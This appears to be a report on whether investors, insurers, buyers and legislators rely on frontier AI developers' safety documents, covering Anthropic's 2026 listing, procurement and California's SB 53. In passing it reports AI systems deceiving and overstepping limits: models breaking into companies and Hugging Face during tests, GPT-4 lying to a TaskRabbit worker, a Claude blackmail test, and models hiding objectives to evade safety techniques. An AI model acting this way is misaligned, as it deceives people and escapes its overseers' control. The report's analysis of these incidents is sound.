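Journalists also reported on Google's silence in 2026. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, pointed out that Google had been one of the few AI developers not to disclose a security lapse. TechSpot wrote in the headline of *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) that Google "kept it quiet for months". Anews reported that Google had known for about seven weeks.

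However, the delay may have helped Google. Engadget told its readers that the scenario probably sounded familiar by then, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all gone first. Google's account was also more flattering than Anthropic's, since Claude had not stopped when it suspected it was inside a real company. A developer that discloses a problem can expect bad headlines straight away, but one that keeps quiet may never face any if the press doesn't find out.

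So far, any penalty has been too small to stop Anthropic from publishing. Its cards became much longer over the following year, and it later disclosed its own intrusions and the failure of its bioweapons filters. New laws explain some of this, but they require far less detail. Anthropic's June study suggests that a developer could soften the penalty by testing competitors' models as well and publishing the results together.

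A developer dropping a type of test from its cards after embarrassing coverage would be better evidence of a penalty. No such case is publicly known, but outsiders would struggle to spot one, because a company that stops running a test has no unpublished result for them to find.

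## Do investors and insurers price what the documents say?

When Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026, investors had to value a frontier developer and could read its own account of the dangers. Their reported reasons for raising or lowering the price were mostly financial. To set a premium, insurers need to know how often a model causes losses, but a system card reports how often it fails a test.

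### How a disclosure could reach an investor

Before large investors buy into a private company, they inspect its accounts and contracts and question its managers. They could also ask for unpublished test results, but outsiders rarely learn what they asked. A scorecard from PitchBook (2026), which sells research to investors, gives some idea of what professionals look for. Before Anthropic's filing, PitchBook estimated that an emergency move away from the computing power Anthropic rents from SpaceX's xAI division would cost $3 billion to $5 billion, and called this "the priced risk". It also scored Anthropic's governance at 8.0, but thought the filing could move that score anywhere from 5.5 to 8.5. The governance score is relevant to safety because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must by law balance its mission against shareholders' returns. But the score concerns who makes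 the decisions, not what the models did in tests.

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a registration statement, called an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Its main part, the prospectus, lists "risk factors", meaning things that could hurt the business. Listed companies update these risk factors in their annual reports.

Shareholders of a listed company can also propose resolutions, such as one asking the board to report on how it manages AI risks. Most of these votes are advisory. The founders of Alphabet and Meta hold shares with extra votes, so a proposal there can get a low total despite substantial outside support. If insiders with 60% of the votes all oppose a proposal and it gets 20% overall, half of the outside votes were in favour. Microsoft and Amazon have no controlling group, so their totals are easier to interpret.

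Anthropic's new shareholders will have little power to force a change. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the filing to mean that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special class of share. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and other strategic investors agreed to buy another $26 billion of stock, but those shares carry no votes, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic vs OpenAI*.

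### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had given the SEC a confidential draft of its registration statement. OpenAI announced its own confidential filing a week later, according to Wehner's *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (2026). Anthropic made its filing public on 26 October and listed on 19 November. OpenAI had also planned to list in 2026, but Exame's *OpenAI enfrenta resistência para captar US$ 20 bilhões* (2026) reports that it now intends to list in the first half of 2027. OpenAI can keep its filing confidential until 15 days before it starts presenting the offer to investors (AllMind, *Anthropic IPO Preview*).

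Risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. SpaceX, which listed in June, used 38 pages out of more than 250, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic's risk section has 69,800 words, about as many as the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, and would take almost five hours to read at the same pace. The full filing would take about 17 hours.

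A long list of risks is partly a legal defence, since it makes it harder for investors to claim they weren't warned. Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies new listings, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

Some of Anthropic's warnings were still unusual. It told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that it also described its models as getting better at circumventing some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and said that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". That admission matters to anyone relying on a system card, because the card's reliability depends on the tests behind it.

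Anthropic also warned that it might discover a model's new capabilities only after releasing it, and then have to withdraw or retrain it at significant expense. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes this passage. This warning is more useful to an investor than the one about existential risk, because an analyst can use the company's sales to estimate the cost of withdrawing a popular model. Selling Anthropic's shares offers no protection against extinction, which would also wipe out every other investment.

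Reporters at CBS News and Fortune found the warnings extraordinary, while Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had played the danger down a good deal. He wrote that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly, treated most alignment problems as prosaic, and tried to sound as much like a normal business as possible. These reactions are compatible because the warnings were stark for a prospectus but mild next to what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said. Nolan notes that Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%.

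Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that Anthropic counted harms to other people only where they might become a cost to Anthropic. For example, the filing mentioned overreliance on AI once and did not mention that workers might lose their skills. Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, wants the company to publish a second document on risks to the public. A prospectus is for people buying shares, so the omission is unsurprising, but it means a prospectus can't replace a risk report.

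Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals did, but would slow its development only as part of an industry-wide effort. This is consistent with the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic adopted in February, which dropped its unconditional pledge to pause. When a researcher resigned in September, before the listing, and accused Anthropic of "gambling with our lives", the company tried to reassure people by citing that policy and its tests for dangerous capabilities, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

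### What moved the valuations

If investors factored safety documents into prices, valuations might have fallen after a developer weakened a commitment or disclosed a serious incident. The table lists valuations from 2026 alongside the circumstances reported at the time.

| Date | Company | Valuation | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | $380 billion | Funding round |
| March | OpenAI | $852 billion | Funding round |
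| May | Anthropic | $965 billion | Funding round, three months after the pause pledge changed |
| September | OpenAI | At least $1.4 trillion (sought) | Two months after the Hugging Face break-in |
| Early October | Anthropic | Up to $2 trillion | Estimate by prospective buyers |
| Later in October | Anthropic | $1.4 to $1.5 trillion | Estimate after a briefing on its finances |
| Early November | Anthropic | $1.2 to $1.3 trillion | Estimate after a 6.4% fall in the Nasdaq 100 index |
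| 19 November | Anthropic | About $1.5 trillion | Price of the public offering |
| 1 December | OpenAI | $1.25 trillion (sought) | Weak demand from investors |

The Tech Trenches newsletter article *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* compares the change to the pause pledge with the two Anthropic funding rounds. The February round closed twelve days before the new policy took effect, so only the May round could show a reaction to it. By then, the company's valuation had risen by about 150%. Investors had an obvious reason to pay more. Anthropic earned $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, compared with $4.6 billion in all of 2025. The weaker pledge clearly did not deter investors, but these figures don't show whether it attracted them.

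The fall in Anthropic's estimated value during the autumn also had financial explanations. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* links one reduction to the company's briefing on its accounts and the next to the drop in the wider market. Mowshowitz found that prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes such as a company's valuation, marked Anthropic down by about 4% in response to its slower revenue growth in the third quarter. The prospectus came out in the same weeks as these revisions and might have had some effect, but most of its warnings repeated what the company had been saying for years.

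Some investors worried about matters closer to safety, including a regulatory crackdown by the next Congress and growing public hostility to AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*. Gizmodo, relaying a CNBC report, had earlier described plans to list public hostility as a key risk factor in Anthropic's prospectus. Investors with these worries would care more about how voters and politicians react to an incident than about the details of a system card.

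Demand was still strong. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78, and they ended their first day at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Analysts quoted in the article discussed the company's growth, a possible AI bubble and whether the industry's spending would pay off. Funds that track a stock index have to buy what is in the index without forming a view of the company, and the research firm Intropic estimated that they would take up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

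OpenAI is the more interesting case because its models had caused the summer's most serious known incident, the break-in at Hugging Face. Two months later, in September, it was seeking $30 billion at a valuation at least 64% higher than in March. By December it had cut the target to $20 billion and the valuation to $1.25 trillion, still 47% higher than in March. Exame, citing the Financial Times, reports that investors compared OpenAI's quarterly operating loss of about $13.5 billion with Anthropic's $567 million and doubted that the two companies should be worth similar amounts.

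Safety problems may have affected OpenAI's finances indirectly. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over safety problems in September, and its next release, GPT-6.2, sold poorly. A Wall Street Journal article, republished by the Hindustan Times as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, puts OpenAI's annualised revenue in November nearly 20% below its internal forecast. The Journal blamed the reception of GPT-6.2, not the shelved model. But if GPT-6.1 would have sold better, its safety problems cost the company money, and investors would have seen the effect in the sales figures without reading any safety document.

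A cleaner test would compare a developer's share price with a market index in the hours after it published a risk report or disclosed an incident. Researchers couldn't run this test on Anthropic's intrusions in July or its August risk report, because its shares were not yet trading, and OpenAI is still private. Alphabet and Meta are listed, but both earn most of their money from advertising, so any effect of a model card would be very hard to separate from other news. Researchers can now run this test on Anthropic, although its shares have been volatile, falling below the listing price at one point and later rising to 45% above it.

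### When a safety claim becomes a securities claim

Investors who ignore a safety document when they buy shares may cite it in a lawsuit if they later lose money. People who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company in an American court if its registration statement contained a false statement on a material matter or left out something needed to make it accurate. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably have considered it important. These buyers do not have to prove that the company knew about the error or omission. Statements made elsewhere, including in a system card or a blog post, can also support a claim, but investors have to show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, that they relied on it, and that it caused their loss.

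Suppose a listed developer tells investors that it tests every model as its safety framework requires, but skips a required test. The model later breaks into a customer's systems, the omission becomes public and the share price falls by 10%. Investors who bought after the false statement could argue that the statement had kept the price too high. Their lawyers would have to compare the framework with the system card, as The Midas Project did for GPT-5.3-Codex, but the lawyers could be paid for the work.

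Most discrepancies in safety documents would not support an investor lawsuit. The missing survey answer that Anthropic counted as a "no" weakened its argument about automated research, but an investor would struggle to show that the error affected the company's value. Vague claims are also hard to sue over. Anthropic's September statement that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" is closer to ordinary boasting than to a claim that someone could prove false.

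Anthropic warned investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation", and Chakravorti treats this as a sign that the company saw its own candour as a risk. Such statements could help someone harmed by a model show that the company had foreseen the harm. But shareholders could not easily claim that the company had hidden a danger it had described in public. A company's lawyers might therefore encourage it to describe risks broadly but avoid precise promises about what it will do.

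They would also want it to mention incidents that have already happened, because a company can mislead investors by presenting a known problem as a possibility. Anthropic cited the year's cybersecurity incidents when discussing autonomous AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

### What an insurer needs to know

An ordinary business insurance policy may cover a loss caused by AI without mentioning AI. For example, it may cover negligent advice regardless of what tool the business used. An insurer that doesn't want this risk can exclude AI losses from the policy. It can also sell separate cover for specified AI failures. Either way, an underwriter, who decides whether to offer cover and at what price, needs some way to tell good risks from bad ones.

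A developer's system card is of limited help in insuring a business that uses the developer's model. Every applicant that uses the same version of Claude has the same card, so an insurer can't use it to tell which of them is more likely to make a claim. That depends much more on the applicant's own controls. A company that lets the model read outside emails and make payments without approval is a worse risk than one that uses it to summarise internal documents. An underwriter has good reason to ask about permissions, human approval and records before asking about the developer's safety framework. The card is more useful for comparing two models or insuring the developer itself.

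Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that after a catastrophic incident "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" might have enough capacity or expertise to cover the loss. The company had good reason to be pessimistic in that section, but the claim is believable because many customers rely on the same model, so one failure could cause losses for many of them at once.

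An insurer might have 10,000 policyholders that all use one model, each with a 1% chance of losing $100,000 in a given year. Losses would average $10 million a year, so each policyholder would have to pay $1,000 a year just to cover claims. That average is the same whether the failures happen separately or all at once, but if they happen all at once, the insurer has a 1% chance each year of owing $1 billion.

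| | Separate failures | One shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Most years | About 100 claims | No claims |
| A very bad year | About $13 million, once in 1,000 years | $1 billion, once in 100 years |

If failures happen separately, the insurer can be fairly sure that its premiums and a modest reserve will cover the losses. If a single flaw costs all 10,000 policyholders $100,000 each at once, the insurer owes $1 billion, which would take a century of premiums to cover. Selling more policies makes this worse if the new customers use the same model. The insurer can cap its total payout, pass some of the risk to other insurers, or exclude the shared failure from coverage.

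The insurance industry as a whole could absorb a $1 billion loss, since it pays far more than that after a major hurricane. But insurers have long records of hurricanes, and they know a storm in Florida won't damage houses in Japan. A flaw in a widely used model could affect customers in both places at the same time.

A system card doesn't report how often a successful attack causes a loss, which an underwriter would need to know to set a premium. In the prompt-injection test in the card for Claude Opus 4, about one attack in nine got through the safeguards. The underwriter would also need to know how many attacks a typical customer faces and how large each loss is. Suppose a customer faces 90 attacks a year, ten succeed, and each loss costs $100,000. If one successful attack in 100 causes a loss, the expected cost is $10,000 a year. If one in 10,000 does, the expected cost is $100 a year,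 and the test result is equally consistent with either rate.

The test result also doesn't show whether the same attack would work on every customer, so the insurer can't tell whether it faces separate failures or one shared by many customers. Developers also replace their models every few months, while a business policy usually lasts a year. An insurer could learn more from claims records, or from incident reports that give the number of customers affected and the cost. California's incident reports might eventually contain some of this information, but they are confidential.

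### Could investors and insurers discipline developers later?

The evidence so far is arguably too early to settle the question. Until November, no company whose main business was frontier AI had publicly traded shares, and safety failures were only beginning to cost developers money. A listed company has to keep updating its risk factors and answer analysts' questions, and it can be sued if it misleads shareholders. If another incident forces a developer to withdraw a successful model, analysts may start checking system cards for early signs of the next incident.

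Index funds might also be useful. They can't avoid Anthropic's shares, but because they own shares in most of the companies that a serious AI accident would damage, they have more reason than an investor in a single developer to press for safety across the industry.

The case for insurers is that, unlike investors, they can refuse cover until a customer fixes a problem, as boiler insurers did by inspecting steam boilers before insuring them. If large customers could not get insurance for a poorly documented model, its developer would lose sales. Insurers would not have to read 200-page cards themselves if they could rely on an auditor's certificate.

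However, investors may also discourage safety commitments. Anthropic refused to let the American government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using them. Nolan reports that Anthropic listed the dispute among its risks and warned that it could lead customers to delay purchases or go elsewhere. Shareholders could therefore lose money because of Anthropic's restraint. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic had played down its willingness to pay for safety, which would make sense if it expected investors to dislike the expense.

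The market may also reward careful developers too little. Anthropic told investors that "a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI" could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation that would hurt its business, even if its own models were not involved. An Anthropic shareholder therefore has a reason to read OpenAI's system cards too. But if one company's accident hurts every developer, the market will not fully punish the company that caused it or reward the ones that avoided it.

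## Do business and government customers use the documents when they buy?

A business that buys access to a frontier model mostly wants to know what the developer will do with its data, what the service costs and whether it is reliable. System cards and safety frameworks seem to play a small part. Since December 2025, American federal agencies have had to request a card when they buy a language model, but the purpose is to check for political bias rather than dangerous capabilities. Several large companies restricted their use of a frontier model in 2026 because they objected to a safety measure.

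### From questionnaire to approval

If a hospital group wanted to use a frontier model to summarise patients' letters, its security team would probably begin by sending the supplier a questionnaire about where it stores data, who can see the data and how it handles breaches. Many businesses have vetted AI suppliers under the policies they already used for other vendors, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Managing AI Risk* (2026). Europe's AI Act may add new questions. Suppliers outside the EU may first encounter the law through a customer's questionnaire, according to *The EU AI Act deadline moved vendor questionnaires will not*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

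The supplier would answer partly with certificates. A common one is a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor examines a company's controls over customers' data. The report saves the hospital from inspecting those controls itself, but it doesn't cover the model's behaviour.

Lawyers would then negotiate how long the supplier keeps the data and who pays if something goes wrong. A system card is of limited use to them. Researchers proposed model cards in 2018 to help technical readers decide whether to use a model. *The Model Card Your Procurement Team Treated Like a Datasheet* (2026), a practitioner's blog post on tianpan.co, warns buyers not to mistake a card for a supplier's commitment. The hospital would struggle to hold a developer to a test score that is not in the contract.

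The card could be more helpful when the hospital tries the model on its own letters. Testers could read about known weaknesses, such as following instructions hidden in a document, and check for them in their own system. A committee would then approve or reject the purchase, and it could prefer one developer over another because of a safety framework or a grade from the AI Safety Index.

Good survey evidence on how often buyers ask for these documents is hard to find. In March 2026 techUK, a British trade association for technology companies, held a workshop with suppliers, buyers, lawyers and risk managers. techUK's *Lessons from the AI procurement frontline* (2026) reports that model cards are "rarely requested", largely because most procurement staff do not know how to interpret them. This claim is based on impressions from that one workshop, not a count of requests.

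In a survey covered by Supply Chain Dive, more than two-thirds of buyers said they would pay extra for AI capabilities if the supplier could show value or productivity gains, and nearly half of enterprise buyers had switched software providers to get better AI features. The reported results don't show whether these buyers also care about safety.

### What suppliers write when buyers ask

The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, has written a questionnaire about AI called the FactSheet. It has 23 open questions on subjects such as training data and test results, and more than 300 public bodies have used it. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) analysed 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 suppliers and public officials.

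In 21 of the 39 FactSheets, the supplier gave no performance results. Most of those suppliers mentioned a measure, such as accuracy, without a figure. Others gave a figure that nobody could interpret, such as 90% accuracy "based on internal testing". Suppliers were much better at explaining what their products were for. Many treated the form as an advertisement, and some feared that competitors would obtain any technical details through public-records requests. One official was content with that, saying it mattered how a product solved the problem, not how it worked.

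Kuehnert and colleagues found that agencies often fell back on SOC 2 reports and similar certificates, and that no comparable certificates existed for a model's behaviour or bias.

These suppliers are mostly small firms, but many build on a frontier developer's model. They often could not answer questions about how that model was trained because the developer had not told them. A city that buys a chatbot built on GPT could find some of this information in OpenAI's system card.

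Kuehnert and colleagues think the FactSheet works better as the start of a conversation than as a basis for a decision. For example, one supplier wrote that it managed bias through "a mandatory human review process", and a city could then ask what the reviewers do. Buyers could use system cards in the same way without anyone outside the negotiation knowing.

### Why buyers have little reason to pay for safety

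A business can be held responsible for what an AI tool does on its behalf, so a hospital that uses one has good reason to worry about a wrong summary or a leaked record. Safety frameworks mainly cover other dangers, such as someone using the same model to help make a biological weapon. The hospital would not have caused that harm and probably would not have to pay for it, and cancelling its subscription would not stop the weapon-maker.

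Suppose two models do the same work, but the safer one costs a company an extra $50,000 a year. Choosing it lowers the expected damage from a serious accident by $2 million a year, spread across everyone the accident might hurt. If the company would bear 1% of that damage, its own expected losses fall by only $20,000 a year. It therefore has a financial reason to buy the more dangerous model, although the safer one would leave everyone together $1.95 million a year better off. The company might choose differently if a court could make it pay for more of the damage, or if its insurer insisted.

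Public bodies are supposed to act in everyone's interest, but they have a similar problem. The University of Bristol's *Guaranteeing public sector adoption of trustworthy AI* describes a conflict of interest in which an agency's wish to use AI can outweigh its duty to protect people's rights.

Buyers have a self-interested reason to follow some safety problems, because a government or developer may withdraw a dangerous model. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reportedly because it feared that people could bypass the safeguards and use the models in cyberattacks. Anthropic temporarily disabled both models. IT Brew's *Should companies plan to switch AI models?* quoted experts who advised businesses to make sure they could switch to another model. That is sensible advice, and easier than predicting the next suspension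 from a system card. But a company planning to build a product on one model for several years might still want to know whether that model is close to a capability threshold.

### What American agencies must request

Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told federal agencies what to request from suppliers of language models. Russell Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which sets purchasing policy for the executive branch. Agencies must ask for:

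- an acceptable use policy, which explains what customers may do with the model
- model, system and/or data cards
- tutorials, developer guides or similar help for users
- a way for users to report outputs that break the memo's principles

Those principles, which come from an executive order President Trump signed in July 2025, require a model to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Agencies that want more information may also ask about bias tests, content filters and changes the developer made to comply with foreign regulations. The memo does not list safety frameworks, risk reports or incident reports, so an official could follow it without reading what a system card says about biological weapons or sabotage.

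However, a footnote allows agencies to use the documents more broadly when comparing offers, if they announce the criteria in advance. An agency could therefore give credit for strong safeguards against misuse. Under the memo, agencies should also make the disclosure requirements material to eligibility and payment, so that they can end a contract if a supplier refuses to correct a violation.

Hickok (2026) criticised the policy in the legal publication Lawfare for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Agencies need to amend those contracts only "to the extent practicable". Frontier developers already publish system cards, so the requirement gives officials a reason to look at them but produces little new information. National security systems are exempt, although Vought encouraged agencies to apply the principles there too. The memo expires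 in December 2027 unless his office extends it.

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules, and there is little evidence yet of what they do with the cards. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, examined 13 purchases in depth, but all the contracts predate the memo. The report still shows why agencies might find the cards hard to use. Officials at all five agencies studied said they had too little access to technical experts, and staff on one Department of Veterans Affairs project struggled to set criteria for choosing a supplier. British defence buyers are also short of technical experts, according to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*.

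Slow purchasing is another problem. Leaders at Veterans Affairs told GAO that a standard contract can take two years to award. In mid-2026 Anthropic was publishing a new system card every few weeks, so a card that officials read at the start of the process would probably describe an outdated model by the end. Vought suggested that agencies consider requiring updated disclosures when a supplier adds features. Buying through an existing contract is faster, but it can leave an agency with less control. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency bought one product this way and then could not require the supplier to keep testing it.

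The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of many agencies, does its own testing. FedScoop reported that the GSA approves families of models based on how they perform on its evaluation sets, and takes the results to a safety board. The GSA also wants to find out whether the models perform as advertised, which it cannot establish from a developer's document.

The GSA has meanwhile been drafting a standard contract clause on AI. The March 2026 draft was titled *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (GSA, 2026). In June the agency retitled it "Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems" (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). The revised draft also exempts trade secrets from the documentation suppliers must provide, according to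 Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

### Customers who changed a purchase

The table lists six decisions by customers to restrict or end their use of a frontier model. None of these customers is known to have relied on a system card or a safety framework.

| Customer | What it reportedly did | Reported reason |
|---|---|---|
| Palantir | Left Fable out of the software it sells | No binding promise that Anthropic would retain no data |
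| Nvidia | Limited Fable to less sensitive work | The same |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Barred staff from using Anthropic's commercial model for proprietary cybersecurity work | Fear of exposing its code |
| A large American utility | Cancelled a test of Fable for running core power infrastructure | No binding promise that Anthropic would retain no data |
| GSA | Kept xAI's Grok off USAi, a platform where federal staff try out models | Mostly safety concerns |
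| GSA | Removed Anthropic from USAi and from its list of approved suppliers | A directive from President Trump |

The first four decisions followed a change in June 2026, when Anthropic began keeping Fable customers' usage logs for 30 days to catch attacks spread over several sessions, each of which might look harmless. The Information's *Anthropic Data Fears Prompt Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen to Restrict Model* broke the story in September. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* added that Anthropic had already lost the utility's business because of a lack of trust. All these accounts go back to one report based on unnamed sources. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to NDTV's *Palantir, Nvidia To Curb AI Use Over Data Safety Fears*.

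The customers' concern was reasonable. Anthropic says it does not train on business customers' data by default, but any logs it stores could still leak. But Steven Swift of the security company Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Palantir, Nvidia and Booz Allen restrict AI models over data security concerns* that a developer basically cannot build adequate safeguards without such logs. Customers bear the risk of a leak, while the logs mainly protect people whom a misused model might harm.

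Palantir kept offering GPT-6 Astra as an alternative because OpenAI had agreed to retain no data, according to Infobae's *Nvidia, Palantir y más empresas le están cerrando la puerta* (2026). OpenAI had rated Astra "Critical" for cyberattacks that same month. Palantir may have been satisfied with OpenAI's safeguards, but data retention seems to have mattered more to it than the rating.

Anthropic made a partial concession. It offered certain customers the option of storing the logs on their own servers, but did not irrevocably promise to retain nothing. Large customers can evidently get a developer to adjust a policy within a few months when their own interests are at stake.

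The government's decision on Grok was closer to a judgment about safety. The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026) reports that a GSA team, in a report on the model's failures, found that Grok tended to comply with unsafe requests when it ran without added safeguards. The agency still kept Grok on its list of approved suppliers. During the Biden administration, the Pentagon's AI office had declined to use Grok, partly because the model's training data was hard to trace and xAI had done too little to look for vulnerabilities. Missing information therefore counted against xAI for a while, but the same office later awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million.

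Anthropic lost the GSA's business because it refused to allow some military and surveillance uses of its models. When it announced the removal, the GSA said it wanted industry partners "who fit the bill". Anthropic's usage policy, the first kind of document on Vought's list, contains limits on these uses. xAI agreed to let the military use its models for every lawful purpose.

OpenAI does not seem to have lost many customers after its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Axios, citing unnamed sources, put the company's annual recurring revenue at nearly $70 billion in late September, compared with press reports of more than $40 billion in mid-August. This is weak evidence that customers didn't mind the break-in, because the figures are unaudited and may not be comparable, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra between the two reports. Some customers may have left over the incident while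 others spent more on the new model.

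## Do legislators and regulators use the documents?

Legislators have used developers' safety documents to design disclosure laws and to argue for them. California's SB 53 legally requires much of what the largest developers already did voluntarily, and the people who prepared it quoted system cards as evidence. There is less evidence that regulators use the documents to supervise developers. California planned two new positions to handle its confidential filings, and its reporting rules did not cover the most serious known incident of 2026. The EU has a much larger office, which spent a year in private talks with developers before it began demanding information in August 2026.

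### Turning company practice into law

Newsom vetoed a stricter AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, reproduces his veto message, in which he said that a state law might be warranted but "must be based on empirical evidence and science". On the day of the veto, he also announced the expert group that later wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*.

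Bommasani and colleagues drew much of their evidence of growing risk from developers, and quoted recent documents from three companies. In its card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic had written of a "substantial probability" that its next model might need the stronger safeguards it required for models that could help novices make weapons of mass destruction. Google had written in its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, published three weeks late, that the model passed an early warning threshold for cyberattacks. The group also quoted OpenAI's "on the cusp" warning about biological threats. Stein-Perlman found that warning poorly explained, but the group simply took it as a sign that the risk was rising.

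The group also relied on other people's reading of the documents, using the 2024 edition of Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index to decide where developers disclosed too little. Companies in that edition scored an average of 47% for transparency about risks and 31% for transparency about safeguards. The index and the group's report were not independent, since Alexander Wan, who wrote about the 2025 index, contributed to the report. Few developers changed their policies to improve their scores, but the index did help to shape a law.

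In the findings at the start of SB 53, which AGORA reproduces, the legislature wrote that major developers had already made publishing a framework "an industry best practice". The dangers that the law covers are also close to those that OpenAI was already testing for. Bommasani and colleagues report that OpenAI rated its risk as "Medium" in three categories in February 2025:

| OpenAI's category | Matching part of SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk |
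|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Expert-level help in creating or releasing such a weapon |
| Cybersecurity | A cyberattack without meaningful human oversight |
| Model autonomy | Evading the control of the developer or user |

The legislature could have taken this list from a source other than OpenAI. The expert group and the Assembly committee both cited an international scientific report that covers the same three dangers, and many of the people who worry about these dangers talk to one another. The law's requirements are stronger evidence of borrowing. A developer must describe how it defines and assesses its capability thresholds, "which may include multiple-tiered thresholds", and how it applies safeguards based on the results. OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" levels are tiers of this kind, and Anthropic's policy had similar ones.

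But the legislature copied the form of these frameworks without their content. When Anthropic published the Claude 3.7 card, its threshold for stronger safeguards was a model's ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons of mass destruction. An outsider can at least argue about whether a model has reached that level. SB 53 only requires a developer to set and describe a threshold, so a developer could raise its threshold and still comply, as long as it published and justified the change.

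The legislature also wrote in its findings that the public needed "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". It made reporting mandatory but set no common format or test. Because a system card can serve as the transparency report, the developers with the most detailed system cards had little to change.

### Quoting system cards

The committee analysis of SB 53, prepared for a hearing on 11 September 2025, cites OpenAI's GPT-4 system card and the Claude Opus 4 system card in its discussion of loss of control. The GPT-4 card describes the model trying to hire a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to block bots. The model claimed to be a person with impaired vision. For Claude Opus 4, the committee's footnote cites page 27, which describes the blackmail test that newspapers had reported in May.

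The committee noted that these behaviours appeared in research settings, but it left out the GPT-4 card's more reassuring results and the forced choice in Anthropic's test. Legislators therefore saw much the same selection of findings as newspaper readers, with fewer of the qualifications.

The quotations also came too late to have much effect on the bill. The Senate had already passed it 37 to 0, and the same committee had approved an earlier version 10 to 0. In early September, legislators had weakened it to meet opponents' objections. They dropped the outside audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) shows that the July version would have made developers publish their assessments of risk from internal use. In the final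 version, they send summaries to the state in confidence. Newsom signed the bill 18 days after the hearing.

The privacy committee made better use of the documents when it compared what several companies published instead of relying on one memorable anecdote. It observed that model cards varied so much in detail that readers might wrongly think some models were safer than others, which is a reason to require a minimum level of disclosure.

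Legislators elsewhere have used disclosures to question companies and regulators. The 60 British parliamentarians who complained about the late Gemini card are one example. Another is Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, who asked the European Commission whether it had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. He asked this after revelations about Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The Commission replied with staffing figures, which give outsiders some idea of how much supervision it can do.

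### Who reads the confidential filings?

California's Office of Emergency Services and the EU's AI Office both receive information that the public does not see, but they have very different resources.

| | California's Office of Emergency Services | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Receives | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use | Full frameworks and model reports from signatories of the Code; incident reports |
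| Staff | Two positions proposed for SB 53 | More than 140, including over 40 in the AI safety unit |
| Power to demand more | None under SB 53 | Documents and access to models, since 2 August 2026 |
| Known action | Said that the Hugging Face break-in was not reportable | Private talks with developers; information requests to more than 30 companies |

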